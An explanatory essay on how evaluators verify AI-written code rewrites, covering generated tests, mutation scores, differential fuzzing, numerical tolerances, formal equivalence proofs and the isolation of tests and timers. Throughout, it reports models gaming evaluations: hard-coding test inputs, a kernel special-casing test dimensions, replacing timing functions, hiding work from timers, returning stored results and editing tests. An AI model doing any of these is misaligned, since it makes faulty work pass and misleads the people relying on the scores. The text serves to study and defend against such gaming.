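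A test that compared the whole output would probably have caught the mistake. Whoever wrote the suite may have ignored the order because the old version always preserved it, or because nothing depended on it. In the second case, the rewrite is fine. A test suite therefore reflects its writer's judgment about which behaviour matters. More tests help, but they can't establish that the two versions are equivalent. A log of 20 records, each of one of ten types, can take 10²⁰ forms, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take over 3,000 years.

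### Coverage and mutation score

*Coverage* is the share of a program's executable lines that run during the tests. Low coverage is a clear warning, since a test can't detect a fault in a line it never runs. High coverage is much weaker evidence that the tests would catch a fault. For example, the suite that ignores the order of the records may well run every line of the log routine, but it would still miss a change in that order.

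The *mutation score* measures how well a test suite detects faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, plants one small fault in each, and runs the suite on every copy. The score is the share of these copies, called mutants, that fail at least one test. If the suite detects 15 of 20 mutants, its score is 75%. One mutant of the log routine might keep the last copy of a duplicate record instead of the first, and return read, open, write in the example above. The suite that ignores order would miss this mutant, which would lower its score.

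Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so even a perfect suite may have a mutation score below 100%. Planted faults are also small and local, while a model may replace the whole algorithm. A high score shows that the suite catches small faults, but it doesn't measure how likely the suite is to catch a model's mistake.

### TESEARCH: tests for an agent's scaffold

*Small but Mighty* (Cheng, Cheng et al., 2026) uses both measures to generate tests for agents that rewrite themselves. Its system, TESEARCH, asks a language model to write a test suite for one module (a single file of code), then scores the suite by multiplying its coverage by its mutation score. In later rounds, TESEARCH gives the model two earlier suites, the lines that no test ran and the mutants that survived, and asks for a better suite of a given size. Searching for quality alone would favour large suites, but an evaluator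 has to run the suite on every rewrite, so TESEARCH keeps the best suites of each size.

On 129 Python modules, with GPT-5.4 as the model, the final suites had 39 tests on average. They covered 99.5% of the lines and detected 92.0% of a set of mutants that the search had not used. OpenEvolve, the strongest competitor with the same model, covered 96.3% of the lines and detected 85.8% of the mutants with about 52 tests.

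Cheng and colleagues then tested whether such suites catch bad rewrites of a real scaffold. They used mini-swe-agent, an open-source coding agent whose scaffold is a few hundred lines of Python. GPT-5.4 revised each of eight modules 64 times, following paired instructions. One instruction in each pair asked for an improvement that left the behaviour unchanged, and the other asked for a similar edit that changed it. For example, one asked the model to replace a list with a set where no code relied on order or duplicates, and the other asked for the same replacement where some code did, which is the mistake made in the log routine.

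Two people checked whether each revision did what its instruction asked. Of the 512 revisions, 470 remained, of which 217 changed the module's behaviour and 253 preserved it. The evaluator rejected a revision if it failed tests that the original module had passed.

| | Repository's own tests | TESEARCH |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-changing revisions rejected | 25.3% | 59.9% |
| Behaviour-preserving revisions rejected (false alarms) | 0% | 4.0% |
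| Average time per decision | 5.9 s | 3.5 s |

The repository's tests missed three quarters of the harmful revisions. They did worst on the module that sends requests to the language model, where they rejected 2.6% of them and TESEARCH rejected 42.1%. On the module that merges configuration settings, the repository's tests rejected 57.9% and TESEARCH rejected 94.7%. Cheng and colleagues explain that the repository's tests check that a module does its main job, while the generated tests also check details such as a separator or a default value. In a scaffold, these details often matter because other code or the model reads the output. One revision read the clock only once, at the start, so every later message to the model carried the same outdated time.

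Suppose a model proposes 100 rewrites meant only to improve speed, and 20 of them change the program's behaviour. Without tests, 20% of the accepted rewrites would be faulty. The repository's tests would reject 5 of the faulty rewrites and accept the other 95 rewrites, of which 15 (about 16%) would be faulty. TESEARCH would accept 8 faulty rewrites and 77 of the 80 harmless ones, so about 9% of the rewrites it accepted would be faulty.

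A rate of 9% is still high for a program that changes repeatedly. If the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of ten accepted rewrites is faulty, compared with 82% under the repository's tests.

The comparison between the two suites is more reliable than the absolute rates, because both suites ran on the same revisions. GPT-5.4 introduced the changes in behaviour on request, and mistakes that models make unintentionally may be easier or harder to detect. The two annotators agreed well but not perfectly, with a kappa of 0.74 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). The 42 revisions that dropped out may also have included some of the hardest to judge.

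Every generated test has to pass on the existing code, so the suite preserves old behaviour, including bugs. If an old log routine wrongly dropped the last record, a generated test could require the new one to drop it too, and the evaluator would reject a rewrite that fixed the bug. This is acceptable when a rewrite is only meant to make the program faster. When it is meant to change behaviour, somebody has to decide which failing tests are out of date.

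### Comparing old and new on random inputs

An evaluator that still has the old program can test a rewrite without a list of expected results by generating random inputs, running both versions on each, and comparing the outputs. This method is called *differential testing*. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) explains that if two programs that should do the same thing disagree, at least one has a bug, while agreement only suggests that they are correct. Differential testing can't detect a bug that both versions share, because they give the same wrong output.

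Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, applied this method to Python programs that six language models had rewritten to be faster or simpler. The prompts told the models to return a program unchanged if they could not safely improve it. Dristi and Dwyer removed rewrites that failed to compile or ran too long, then ran each of the remaining 3,538 on 1,000 or 2,000 random inputs. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the rewrites gave a different result from the original at least once.

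About 22% of these faulty rewrites (202 of 933) passed the existing tests. If every rewrite that matched the original also passed, about 7% of the rewrites that passed were faulty. The models were old by the standards of late 2026 (GPT-4o did best), and newer ones probably break fewer programs. The tests' weakness depends less on the model. For programs with 21 tests on average, the tests missed about the same share of faulty rewrites as for programs with three. The programs with more tests were also more complex and therefore harder to test, but Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the extra tests ran through the same parts of the code.

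Random testing can also miss rare differences. If two versions disagree on a share p of the inputs that the generator produces, the chance that n inputs all miss the difference is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a rewrite behaves differently on one input in 1,000, a test with 2,000 random inputs has about a 14% chance of missing the difference. The input generator matters even more than the number of inputs. If it fills each log with random strings of 20 letters, practically no record will appear twice, and a deduplication routine that removes nothing would pass. A better generator repeats records on purpose and adds pairs that differ only in their time stamps. It also has to follow the program's rules for valid inputs, or the test will find differences that don't matter. Dristi and Dwyer used rules that GPT-4 inferred from the code and people then checked.

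### Rewrites that fit the tests

A search makes gaps in the tests more dangerous, because it tries many candidates and keeps any that pass. Researchers met this problem before language models, in automatic program repair. GenProg, one of the best-known repair systems, used a genetic search to change a program until it passed all its tests. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects.

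Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found correct ones for only 2 of the 105 bugs. For 37 of the 55 supposed repairs, no patch produced the right output on the test inputs. Some of the tests had checked only whether the program ended without reporting an error. Of the 110 patches that produced the right outputs, 104 amounted to deleting functionality, for example by removing a block of code or ending a function early. Some deletions removed important checks and created new security holes.

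Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a much simpler system that could only remove functionality, and it found correct patches for three defects. When they added tests that exposed GenProg's wrong patches and ran GenProg again, it produced no patches. Better tests can stop bad rewrites but can't make a weak proposer find good ones. Several later tools generate new test inputs to expose patches that fit only the existing tests, according to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020).

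Language models write far more sensible patches than GenProg did. But deleting functionality is rewarded even more in a search for speed than in a search for bug fixes, because a program that does less usually finishes sooner. If the tests miss an unusual case, a rewrite can therefore score higher by no longer handling it.

*Hidden tests*, such as those in Accelerate Bench's private verifier, use inputs that the proposer can't see while it works, which makes it harder to fit a rewrite to the tests. They lose some value if the proposer learns after each round which tests failed, since it can then adjust its code to pass them one by one.

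When test inputs are neither hidden nor varied, agents can propose code that is correct only for those inputs. This happened in the competition in which Claude and GPT agents optimised kernels for FuriosaAI's chip, where the official grader at first ran each kernel on a single fixed input. The agents proposed shortcuts, which Chun calls folds, that built known properties of this input into the code. One fold assumed that the word being processed was always at position 137 in the text. The kernel could then skip a calculation that depends on the position, but it would give wrong results at other positions.

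Chun at first accepted the folds to see how far they could raise the score, and nothing else in the loop blocked them. The agents never built a planned automatic check for suspicious constants, and the model that judged candidates in its place had instructions to accept folds.

During the competition, the organisers introduced a grader with three inputs that differed in position and other values. By Chun's reading of its code, 6 of the 10 folds would fail it. The three inputs were still fixed and public, however, and the other four folds still passed. Chun briefly allowed those four, then banned every fold with a rule that nothing in a kernel may stand in for a quantity of the test inputs. The published results exclude all 44 graded entries that contained folds.

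Chun counts folds as cheating, because a kernel with a fold doesn't compute the required function, and recommends varying the test inputs and banning such shortcuts from the start. The final kernels calculate the position-dependent values on the chip, and their results match the reference to within one rounding step at every position from 0 to 32,767. However, they ran only on generated inputs, not with the real model's weights.

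### How much numerical error to allow

For most numerical code, requiring identical output would be too strict. A computer stores fractional numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of operations can change the result. With seven digits, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A fast kernel often splits a long sum into parts that the chip adds at the same time, which changes the order.

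Evaluators therefore accept differences up to a limit, the *tolerance*. *Kaizen* (2026), a system that tests model-translated programs for supercomputers, runs the original and the translation on the same random inputs and lets its users configure how it measures the error. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, accept a kernel's output if every number in it satisfies

|candidate − reference| ≤ 0.001 + 0.001 × |reference|.

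A candidate can be off by 0.003 and still pass when the reference value is 2, and it can return 0 when the reference value is 0.0005. So a kernel whose correct outputs all lie below 0.001 could pass by filling its output with zeros.

A much stricter tolerance rejects correct kernels. Zhang and colleagues estimate that rounding errors in a correct kernel can reach about 0.0006 when it chains several long sums. When they lowered the tolerance to 0.0001, the share of single-operation problems that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, while its average speedup on the solved problems rose from 0.90× to 1.25×. The average rose because the stricter limit mainly removed problems with long sums, on which the model's kernels were usually slower than the baseline.

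A loose tolerance lets a model trade accuracy for speed. NVIDIA's recent chips have a mode called TF32, which rounds the inputs of a matrix multiplication to about three significant digits and can make the multiplication up to eight times as fast. The speedup is worth the lost precision for many neural networks, but it comes from the rounding rather than from better code.

Like the small losses that TRUST allows, such errors can add up if the evaluator compares each candidate only with the incumbent. Comparing every candidate with the same high-precision reference prevents this.

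### Two corrections to a kernel benchmark

KernelBench, which Zhang and colleagues revised, has 250 problems. In each one, a model receives PyTorch code and has to write a faster kernel that does the same computation. The standard evaluation timed PyTorch with TF32 switched off, so a kernel that merely called NVIDIA's matrix routines in TF32 mode could appear much faster. Any user could get the same gain by changing one PyTorch setting. Their first correction was to switch TF32 on for the baseline.

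The second was a hidden test suite. The standard test inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, so they are never negative. Zhang and colleagues also tested each kernel with these numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1.

Testing with negative inputs exposed the largest false speedup. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the test's exact dimensions, 4,096 by 393,216, and if so returned it unchanged. The standard test measured a 374× speedup. The kernel computed ReLU correctly for inputs of any other size, so a test that varied only the dimensions would have missed the shortcut.

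Changing the scale of the inputs revealed subtler errors. One kernel calculated a variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. This formula is mathematically correct, but rounding can make the result inaccurate when the two terms are large and nearly equal. For the values 1,000 and 1,001, the variance is 1,001,000.5 − 1,001,000.25 = 0.25, but a computer that kept only seven digits would get 0 or 1. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs and rose to 0.236 on inputs three times as large.

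A fairer baseline and hidden tests together lowered the average speedup of GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, from 1.43× to 0.88×. On problems that combine several operations, the baseline alone lowered it from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the hidden tests lowered it further to 0.85×. On single operations, where shortcuts are easiest, the hidden tests lowered it from 1.37× to 1.17×, and the baseline lowered it to 0.90×. Across all seven models, the baseline alone halved at least one model's speedup on 21.2% of the problems. The hidden tests alone exposed at least one faulty kernel on 11.6%, and both corrections mattered on another 2.4%.

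GPT-5.5 still beat the corrected baseline on 53% of the problems, so the models can be useful proposers despite an average speedup below 1×. They had only one turn per attempt, with no feedback from a compiler or a timer. In BF16, a less precise number format for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5 averaged a 1.63× speedup on the problems with several operations.

To look for remaining shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues had two models read the code of all 453 kernels that had passed the hidden tests and still beat the baseline. Both models flagged the same six, and a manual review found that four were real shortcuts. In one, Kimi K2.6 multiplied the numbers in a large table by the wrong entries from a list. The output was an average of about a billion products. With random data, the wrong pairing gave nearly the same average, so the error stayed within the tests' tolerance.

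Another of the four is debatable. The kernel calculates running products and stops when one reaches exactly zero. This is correct for ordinary numbers, because every later product is also zero. The result is wrong only if a later entry is infinite or undefined, so the verdict depends on whether such inputs are allowed. But four may be an undercount. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged eight more kernels that used incorrect algebra but stayed within the tolerance.

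When Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs and dimensions from the prompt and had the models write the kernels again, the four shortcuts no longer worked. But hiding the dimensions also prevents a legitimate optimization, because a kernel written for one size can be faster than a general one. The hidden tests therefore change the input values but keep the dimensions. Other evaluators also have to decide which properties of the inputs a rewrite may rely on.

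### Describing the behaviour in words

The tests in TESEARCH and the comparisons with an old version treat whatever the existing program does as correct. A written description could state what the program *should* do. *SpecForge* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which involves some of the researchers behind TESEARCH, uses a model to write *behavioural specifications*, plain-language descriptions of what each part of a program takes in, returns and guarantees. The researchers judge a specification by whether a model that sees only the text can rebuild working code from it.

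"Removes duplicate records" would be a poor specification of the log routine, because a model could follow it and still lose the order. A more precise one is "keeps the first copy of each record, in the original order". SpecForge finds such omissions by running tests in which a model proposes the inputs and the existing code supplies the expected outputs. When the rebuilt code fails, the model revises the specification of one function, rebuilds the whole module and runs all the tests again, because a better specification of one function can break the code for another. SpecForge revises a function's specification only after the functions it calls pass their tests, since otherwise it might try to correct the wrong specification.

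Cheng and colleagues tested the method on 20 Python modules containing 247 functions, classes and methods, and scored the rebuilt code on hidden tests. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 94.9% of these parts passed all their tests, compared with 90.4% for the best earlier method. Adding the specifications to the source code also helped GPT-4o translate modules into Java, raising the share of parts that passed all their tests from 39.7% to 76.2%.

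Another experiment with GPT-4o compared different kinds of feedback. The rebuilt code passed 93.2% of the hidden tests when model-written tests guided the revisions. Using the hidden tests themselves as the guide raised this only to 94.8%, and that figure is somewhat inflated because the same tests guided and scored the work. When a model judged the code by reading it instead of running it, the pass rate was only 73.6%. A much smaller set of generated tests still led to a pass rate of 87.5%, so running the code mattered more than having many tests.

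SpecForge keeps the specifications and discards the rebuilt code, so it doesn't decide whether to accept a rewrite. The specifications could still help an evaluator, because it is easier to judge a sentence about the order of the records than to work out from 39 tests whether the order matters. A person needs to check that sentence because the expected outputs come from running the existing code, so an old bug can end up in the specification as intended behavior.

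## Can a proof replace the tests?

Running a program on every possible 20-record log would take thousands of years, but a proof can cover all of them at once. To prove that a new version g is equivalent to the old version f, someone has to show that

f(x) = g(x) for every permitted input x.

A rewrite proved to match the original code on every input can't contain a shortcut that works only on the test inputs. GPT-5.5's fake ReLU kernel, for example, fails on negative numbers, so no such proof could exist for it.

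No procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of programs. For any program P, suppose version A runs P and then returns 0, while version B returns 0 immediately. A and B are equivalent exactly if P eventually stops. A general equivalence checker could therefore determine whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

Many restricted cases are still tractable. Code without loops that works on fixed-size numbers has a finite number of inputs, so the question always has a computable answer. Two 32-bit inputs have 2⁶⁴ combinations, which would take almost 600 years to try at a billion per second, so checkers reason about formulas instead. Code with loops usually needs a proof by induction. Finding one can be hard, but a computer can check a finished proof, so it doesn't matter whether an unreliable model wrote it.

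### A multiplication and a shift

Moving the digits of a binary number one place to the left doubles it. A compiler can therefore replace x × 8 with x << 3, which shifts x left by three places and is often faster. If the numbers have 8 bits and the processor drops any bits that don't fit, both expressions give the remainder of 8x after division by 256. For x = 40, both give 320 − 256 = 64. The argument works for every x, so it is a complete proof that the two expressions are equal.

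Whether the two versions are equivalent depends on how the language handles overflow. In debug mode, a Rust program stops with an error when a multiplication overflows, but not when a shift pushes bits out. With 8-bit integers, 40 × 8 causes an error and 40 << 3 returns 64, so the versions are not equivalent there.

For a signed integer x, replacing x / 2 with a right shift by one place works when x is 7, since both give 3. But C and many other languages round −7 / 2 towards zero, to −3, while the shift rounds down to −4. Adding 1 to negative numbers before the shift corrects this. Tests that use only positive or even numbers would miss the mistake.

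### Alive2: checking what a compiler did

Compilers make thousands of such replacements. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that checks them in LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. The tool translates the code before and after a change into formulas. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, to look for an input on which the new code does something the old code did not allow. If no such input exists, the change is correct. Otherwise, the solver returns one as a counterexample.

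Alive2 checks *refinement*, which is slightly weaker than equivalence. The new code must give the same result wherever the old code's result is defined, but it may do anything where the old code's behaviour is undefined. In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr give the example of a function that returns x / y and a new version that returns 8888 if y is zero. Division by zero is undefined in LLVM, so the new version refines the old one. The reverse change fails because it would replace a defined result with an undefined one.

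Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own unit tests and reported 47 new bugs, although the tests normally passed. Many of these tests check only the form of the optimised code. Lopes and Regehr explain that a test for replacing a division with a shift might check only that the code contains a shift, which would not catch the error with −7.

Alive2 unrolls loops a fixed number of times, so it can miss errors that appear in later iterations. It found 29 of 36 known LLVM bugs. One of the seven it missed appeared only after about 65,000 iterations.

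Whole applications were much harder to verify. Alive2 tried to check about 12,200 changes that LLVM made to functions or groups of instructions while compiling the database program SQLite. It proved 2,314 of the changes correct (19%) and refuted 38. It ran out of time or memory on 2,202, and 7,543 used features it did not support. Raising the solver's time limit from one to five minutes increased the number of proofs in the application tests by less than 5%.

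### Validators for machine code and circuits

Trying to prove every candidate correct takes too long in a large search. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, avoid this with STOKE, a system that randomly changes machine instructions and tests each candidate before attempting a proof. STOKE could run almost 500,000 tests per second but fewer than 100 proofs per second. It first runs a candidate on 32 test inputs and counts the wrong bits, so an output of 0111 instead of 1111 counts as one error. Only candidates with no errors go to the validator, which attempts the proof, and any counterexample it finds becomes a new test.

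STOKE's version of a multiplication routine used in cryptography ran 1.6 times as fast as the GCC compiler's version at a high optimisation setting. GCC's version used four multiplications where STOKE's used a single instruction. STOKE handles only code without loops, and its validator treats 64-bit multiplication as an unknown operation that gives equal results for equal inputs. The validator therefore can't prove that x × 8 equals x << 3 for 64-bit numbers. This simplification may make it reject a correct rewrite, but won't make it accept a wrong one.

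Circuits suit this approach because each one has a fixed number of wires. For example, (a AND b) OR (a AND c) needs three gates, and a AND (b OR c) needs two. To compare them, a checker can connect both outputs to a gate that gives 1 only if they differ, then use a solver to check whether any input combination makes that gate give 1. Here there are only eight combinations, and none of them does.

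Circuits with registers, which store values between steps, are harder because the result also depends on earlier inputs. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which agents turn networks of gates into compact, readable code. The paper reports that the two final proofs of a run together take a median of 2 seconds and at most 251 seconds. If a rewrite fails, the system keeps the original gates.

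A proof can also be one part of an acceptance rule. In *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* (2026), agents try to lower a circuit's power use. A rewrite must first pass an equivalence check. It must then use less power than the last accepted version, take up at most 10% more area than the original, and meet the required clock speed.

### Rewrites that come with a proof

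An evaluator can require the model to supply a proof with its rewrite instead of relying on a solver. Lean is a language for both programs and proofs, and its small core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. In Dafny, another such language, programmers write the conditions a program must satisfy, and a solver tries to prove them, using hints where it can't finish a proof alone.

Suppose the old program adds up the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, and the new one calculates n(n + 1)/2. Both give 0 for n = 0. If they agree for some n, the loop's next result is

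n(n + 1)/2 + (n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2)/2,

which is what the formula gives for n + 1. So they agree for every n. Lean's natural numbers have no size limit, which this proof needs. With unsigned 8-bit numbers and n = 16, the loop correctly returns 136, but 16 × 17 = 272 overflows to 16, and the formula returns 8.

In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) asked agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to write faster versions of Lean functions and prove them equal to the originals. The agents succeeded on 156 of 189 functions. The median speedup was only 1.12×, but 38 functions became more than twice as fast. The largest gains, up to 128,292×, came from replacing sums with formulas.

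In another case, the old function found the longest increasing sequence within a list by trying every way of including or skipping each number. The new one stored intermediate results in a table and was about 4,500 times as fast. To prove them equal, the agent had to show that each query to the table gives the same result as the old search, whatever number came before.

Ye and colleagues also had agents translate real C, C++, Go and Rust programs into Lean and then optimise 17 of them. One function removed duplicates from a list by searching it repeatedly, and the rewrite instead used a set to track the items already checked. A similar change scrambled the log routine's records, but here the proof guaranteed that the order stayed the same.

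The agents produced 92 proved rewrites in these programs, with an average speedup of 1.86×. The complete programs became only 1.12× faster on average, because they spent much of their time in code that the agents had not changed. They still took nearly seven times as long as the originals in C, C++, Go or Rust, so a user who already has the original would usually be worse off with the proved version.

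### How many rewrites models get through a checker, and at what cost

A language model and a checker work well together when the code is short. In *LPO*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had language models look for improvements that LLVM misses and used Alive2 to check them. If Alive2 refuted a proposal, the model received the counterexample and could try once more. The system found up to 22 of 25 known missed improvements, while two search programs without language models found 15 and 3. It also found 62 new ones. LLVM's developers confirmed 28 of these, and another 13 had already been fixed.

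*LLM-VeriOpt* (Fang, Kang et al., 2026) used Alive2's verdicts to train a small 3-billion-parameter model. The model produced new, correct code less than 20% of the time before training and 90% of the time afterwards. The trained model's code ran 2.3 times as fast as unoptimised code, compared with 2.39 times for LLVM's handwritten optimiser. If Alive2 finds an error or runs out of time, the evaluator can keep the original code.

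Models can also write proofs that a solver can't find. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Trivet, a system that takes a change to LLVM code and looks for a proof and a counterexample at the same time. GPT-5.5 fills the gaps in a prepared proof outline, and Lean checks the result.

| Type of change | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Mean cost |
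|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no loops | 60 | – | 0 | $1.47 |
| Wrong, no loops | – | 60 | 0 | $0.08 |
| Correct, with a loop | 14 | – | 0 | $2.93 |
| Wrong, with a loop | – | 13 | 1 | $0.24 |

The outline made a large difference. Without it, a proof for code with no loops cost $13.23 on average. The costs cover only cases that the model also solved without the outline, so harder cases probably cost more. Trivet handles only integer code and one simple form of loop.

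The undecided change replaced a loop that starts at 0 and adds x n times with the multiplication x × n. This is correct for ordinary numbers. But LLVM has a special value, *poison*, which marks the result of an invalid operation and spreads through calculations. If x is poison and n is 0, the loop never uses x and returns 0, while the multiplication returns poison.

On 15 easy changes, Alive2 took less than a second each and Trivet took about eight minutes. But Alive2 failed to prove within two hours that (x / y) × y is never greater than x for unsigned 32-bit numbers, while Trivet proved it in under six minutes. An evaluator should therefore try the solver first and use a model to write a proof only if the solver fails.

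The evaluation shouldn't ask a model to guess the answer in the remaining cases. Ye and colleagues mention T-LLM, a system that combines a bounded checker with a language model as judge and has a false-acceptance rate of 33.8%.

### What the proof takes for granted

Using the old program as the specification avoids the difficulty of writing one, but it preserves the old program's bugs. Tests generated from existing code have the same problem. For the translated programs, the proofs show only that the new Lean code behaves like the old Lean code. Across 40 translations, the Lean versions passed 88% of the hidden tests that the original programs passed, so some behaviour was wrong before optimisation began.

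Even a written language definition can be unclear. Lopes and colleagues found at least five ways to interpret how one LLVM instruction treats poison, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones. A proof that assumes one interpretation doesn't guarantee that a program will behave correctly if its compiler uses another.

Strict equality rules out many useful changes to floating-point code, since reordering a sum can change its rounding. It even rules out replacing x + 0.0 with x, because −0.0 + 0.0 gives 0.0, which computers distinguish from −0.0. Ye and colleagues suggest proving instead that the results of the original and rewritten code always differ by less than a chosen limit. Such a proof would be stronger than testing the limit on random inputs, but somebody still has to choose the limit, and a loose one could permit harmful errors.

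The tools can also be wrong. While developing Alive2, Lopes and colleagues found six bugs in its solver, Z3, that could make it give false answers. Lean's kernel doesn't depend on such a solver, but Ye and colleagues still have to trust the compiler to turn Lean code into machine code correctly and the hardware to execute that code as its manual describes. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026), which describes a checker for C programs, warns that a different compiler, version or setting could in principle change what the program does.

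Finally, a proof that two programs are equal doesn't show that the rewrite is faster. Ye and colleagues timed the complete programs on 51 tasks, and four did not get faster. They also cite an earlier benchmark that measured an average "speedup" of 1.12× between identical programs, the same as their own median for single functions. They reduced this noise with nine paired timings in alternating order, but the smallest gains are still much less certain than the proofs.

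### How far proof could displace testing

Ye and colleagues are optimistic because agents have become much better at writing proofs. They point to a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and to a compiler that agents built and verified in Lean. Every existing function can serve as its own specification, so there is plenty of code to work on. If proofs keep getting easier to produce, an evaluator could require one for every change to a self-contained function.

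Other papers suggest that proofs won't replace checks on the running program soon. *Compiler-Runtime Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization* (2026) argues that formal checks have limited and unreliable coverage, and adds checks at run time. *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (2026) acknowledges that tests can miss bugs but still uses them, and leaves proof of equivalence to future work.

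Better provers will probably solve many of the cases where today's solvers time out. They will help less with code that reads files or uses a network, because someone first has to describe formally what those operations do, and only tests can show whether the description matches the real system. In the SQLite experiment, unsupported features stopped far more checks than time limits did.

Proofs of equivalence also apply only when a rewrite should preserve behaviour, as a faster log routine should. But the new tools in the Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffolds were meant to change how the agents behaved, so the system had to test whether they helped.

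## How is the evaluator kept out of the rewrite's reach?

Tests and timings are informative only if the rewrite can't alter them. But the evaluator has to run the rewrite to measure it, and while the rewrite runs, it can do whatever its permissions allow, including changing files and starting other programs. If it runs in the same process as the evaluator, it also shares the evaluator's memory. In Python, any code can replace a function that the rest of the process uses, even the one that reads the clock. A rewrite can therefore alter its own score even when the evaluator is external to the proposer.

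Suppose the evaluator reads the clock before and after calling the new log routine, then compares the result with a file of expected answers. If the routine hands most of its work to a background task and returns at once, the measured time might be 0.1 seconds instead of 4. The test can still pass, because the work may finish before the evaluator checks the result. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since programmers often postpone work so that a program responds sooner. That helps a user who is waiting for a page but doesn't reduce the total work.

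The evaluator has to protect at least five things:

| Out of reach | How the score can go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The candidate comes with easier tests | Score it with a clean copy of the tests |
| Reference answers | The candidate returns the stored answer instead of computing it | Keep the answers in a separate process |
| Timers | Work happens outside the timed interval, or the clock function changes | Time from another process until the complete output arrives |
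| Stored results | The candidate reuses the output of an earlier run | Use new inputs and check the outputs of timed runs |
| Acceptance record | The candidate changes its own score or the incumbent's | Let only the evaluator write to the record |

### How often it happens

Lin and colleagues at NVIDIA ran their own optimising agents on the problems in SOL-ExecBench, the benchmark that scores kernels against a hardware limit. They report that their checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of about 4,000. The largest group, 259 submissions, did the arithmetic at lower precision than the problem required and converted the result back, which exploits a loose tolerance but doesn't tamper with the evaluator. Another 134 replaced timing functions, 100 moved work to where the timer didn't record it, and 67 returned stored results. Excluding the precision cases, the checks rejected about 8% of submissions.

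The 14.5% covers only what the checks caught, and some of the rejections may have been mistakes. The submissions were also not independent, because each new group of agents could see and build on all the valid solutions from earlier rounds. One undetected trick could therefore have spread to many later candidates.

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write fast kernels, with the measured speedup as its reward. In an early version, 82 of the 250 programs (32.8%) exploited a gap in the timing. A graphics processor can work on several queues of tasks at once, but the timer measured only the main one. The programs appeared 18 times as fast overall, although the computation was no faster. Li and colleagues changed the timer to wait for every queue, and the final system's average speedup was 3.12×, with a median of 1.42×. The rate of exploits was probably higher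 than NVIDIA's partly because training rewards any trick that works, which makes the model more likely to use it again.

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, had a similar flaw in its evaluation code. It had announced that its AI CUDA Engineer could make kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. In February 2025, outside users found that one of the most impressive examples was slower than the original. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found the flaw, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

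In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) published an exercise that it had used to test job applicants until Claude became too good at it. The goal is to make a program finish in as few clock cycles as possible on a simulated processor. Claude Opus 4.5's best result at launch was 1,487 cycles. On the first day, Anthropic received solutions below 1,300 cycles, but all of them were invalid because a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these it received, so their share of all submissions is unknown.

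One of Anthropic's examples looks more like a misunderstanding than a plan to cheat. The simulator's code supports several processor cores, and Anthropic says that using them was the warm-up in the original exercise, but the public version deliberately allows only one. A model wrote a multi-core solution, saw no speedup, concluded that the one-core limit was a bug, and changed it. An evaluator therefore has to block changes to the test conditions whatever the model's reason.

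An implausibly good score warrants a close look but doesn't prove cheating. The investment firm Paradigm hosts a community leaderboard for the same exercise, and its *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* lists a result of 999 cycles by Claude Fable 5. A rule rejecting all scores below 1,300 cycles would have worked on the first day but would now reject legitimate solutions.

### Separating the candidate from the measurement

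Telling the model to leave the evaluator alone is not enough. Li and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt didn't close the timing gap, so they had to change the measurement.

Tests are the easiest part to protect. Anthropic asks participants to run a command that shows whether the tests folder has changed, but this relies on them to run it and report honestly. It is safer for the evaluator to take only the rewritten file and place it in a fresh copy of everything else. The copy has to be complete. According to its change history, Anthropic replaced a link in the tests folder with a real copy of the "frozen" problem file. With the link, a change to the original file would have affected the tests without changing the folder.

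Read-only tests also block some legitimate rewrites. If a rewrite needs a new library or changes how other code calls a function, the old tests may fail even if the rewrite is good. A person then has to update the tests, which slows the loop.

Running the candidate in a separate process protects the evaluator's memory, as long as the timer and the reference answers stay outside the candidate's process. SOL-ExecBench prepares the reference outputs in a different process from the candidate's. But it also checks the memory addresses of important timing functions before and after each run, presumably because the candidate could otherwise replace them. This check is unnecessary if the candidate can't reach the timer. The candidate's process also needs restricted permissions, since it can still edit a score file if it has write access.

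If the evaluator checks one run and times another, a candidate can do the work in the first and skip it in the second. Lin and colleagues make this harder by running several correctness trials with random inputs and moving the inputs to new memory addresses before each timed run. Checking the outputs of the timed runs prevents it more directly, but takes memory and time. SOL-ExecBench makes 150 timed runs, so keeping a 1 GB output from each would take 150 GB.

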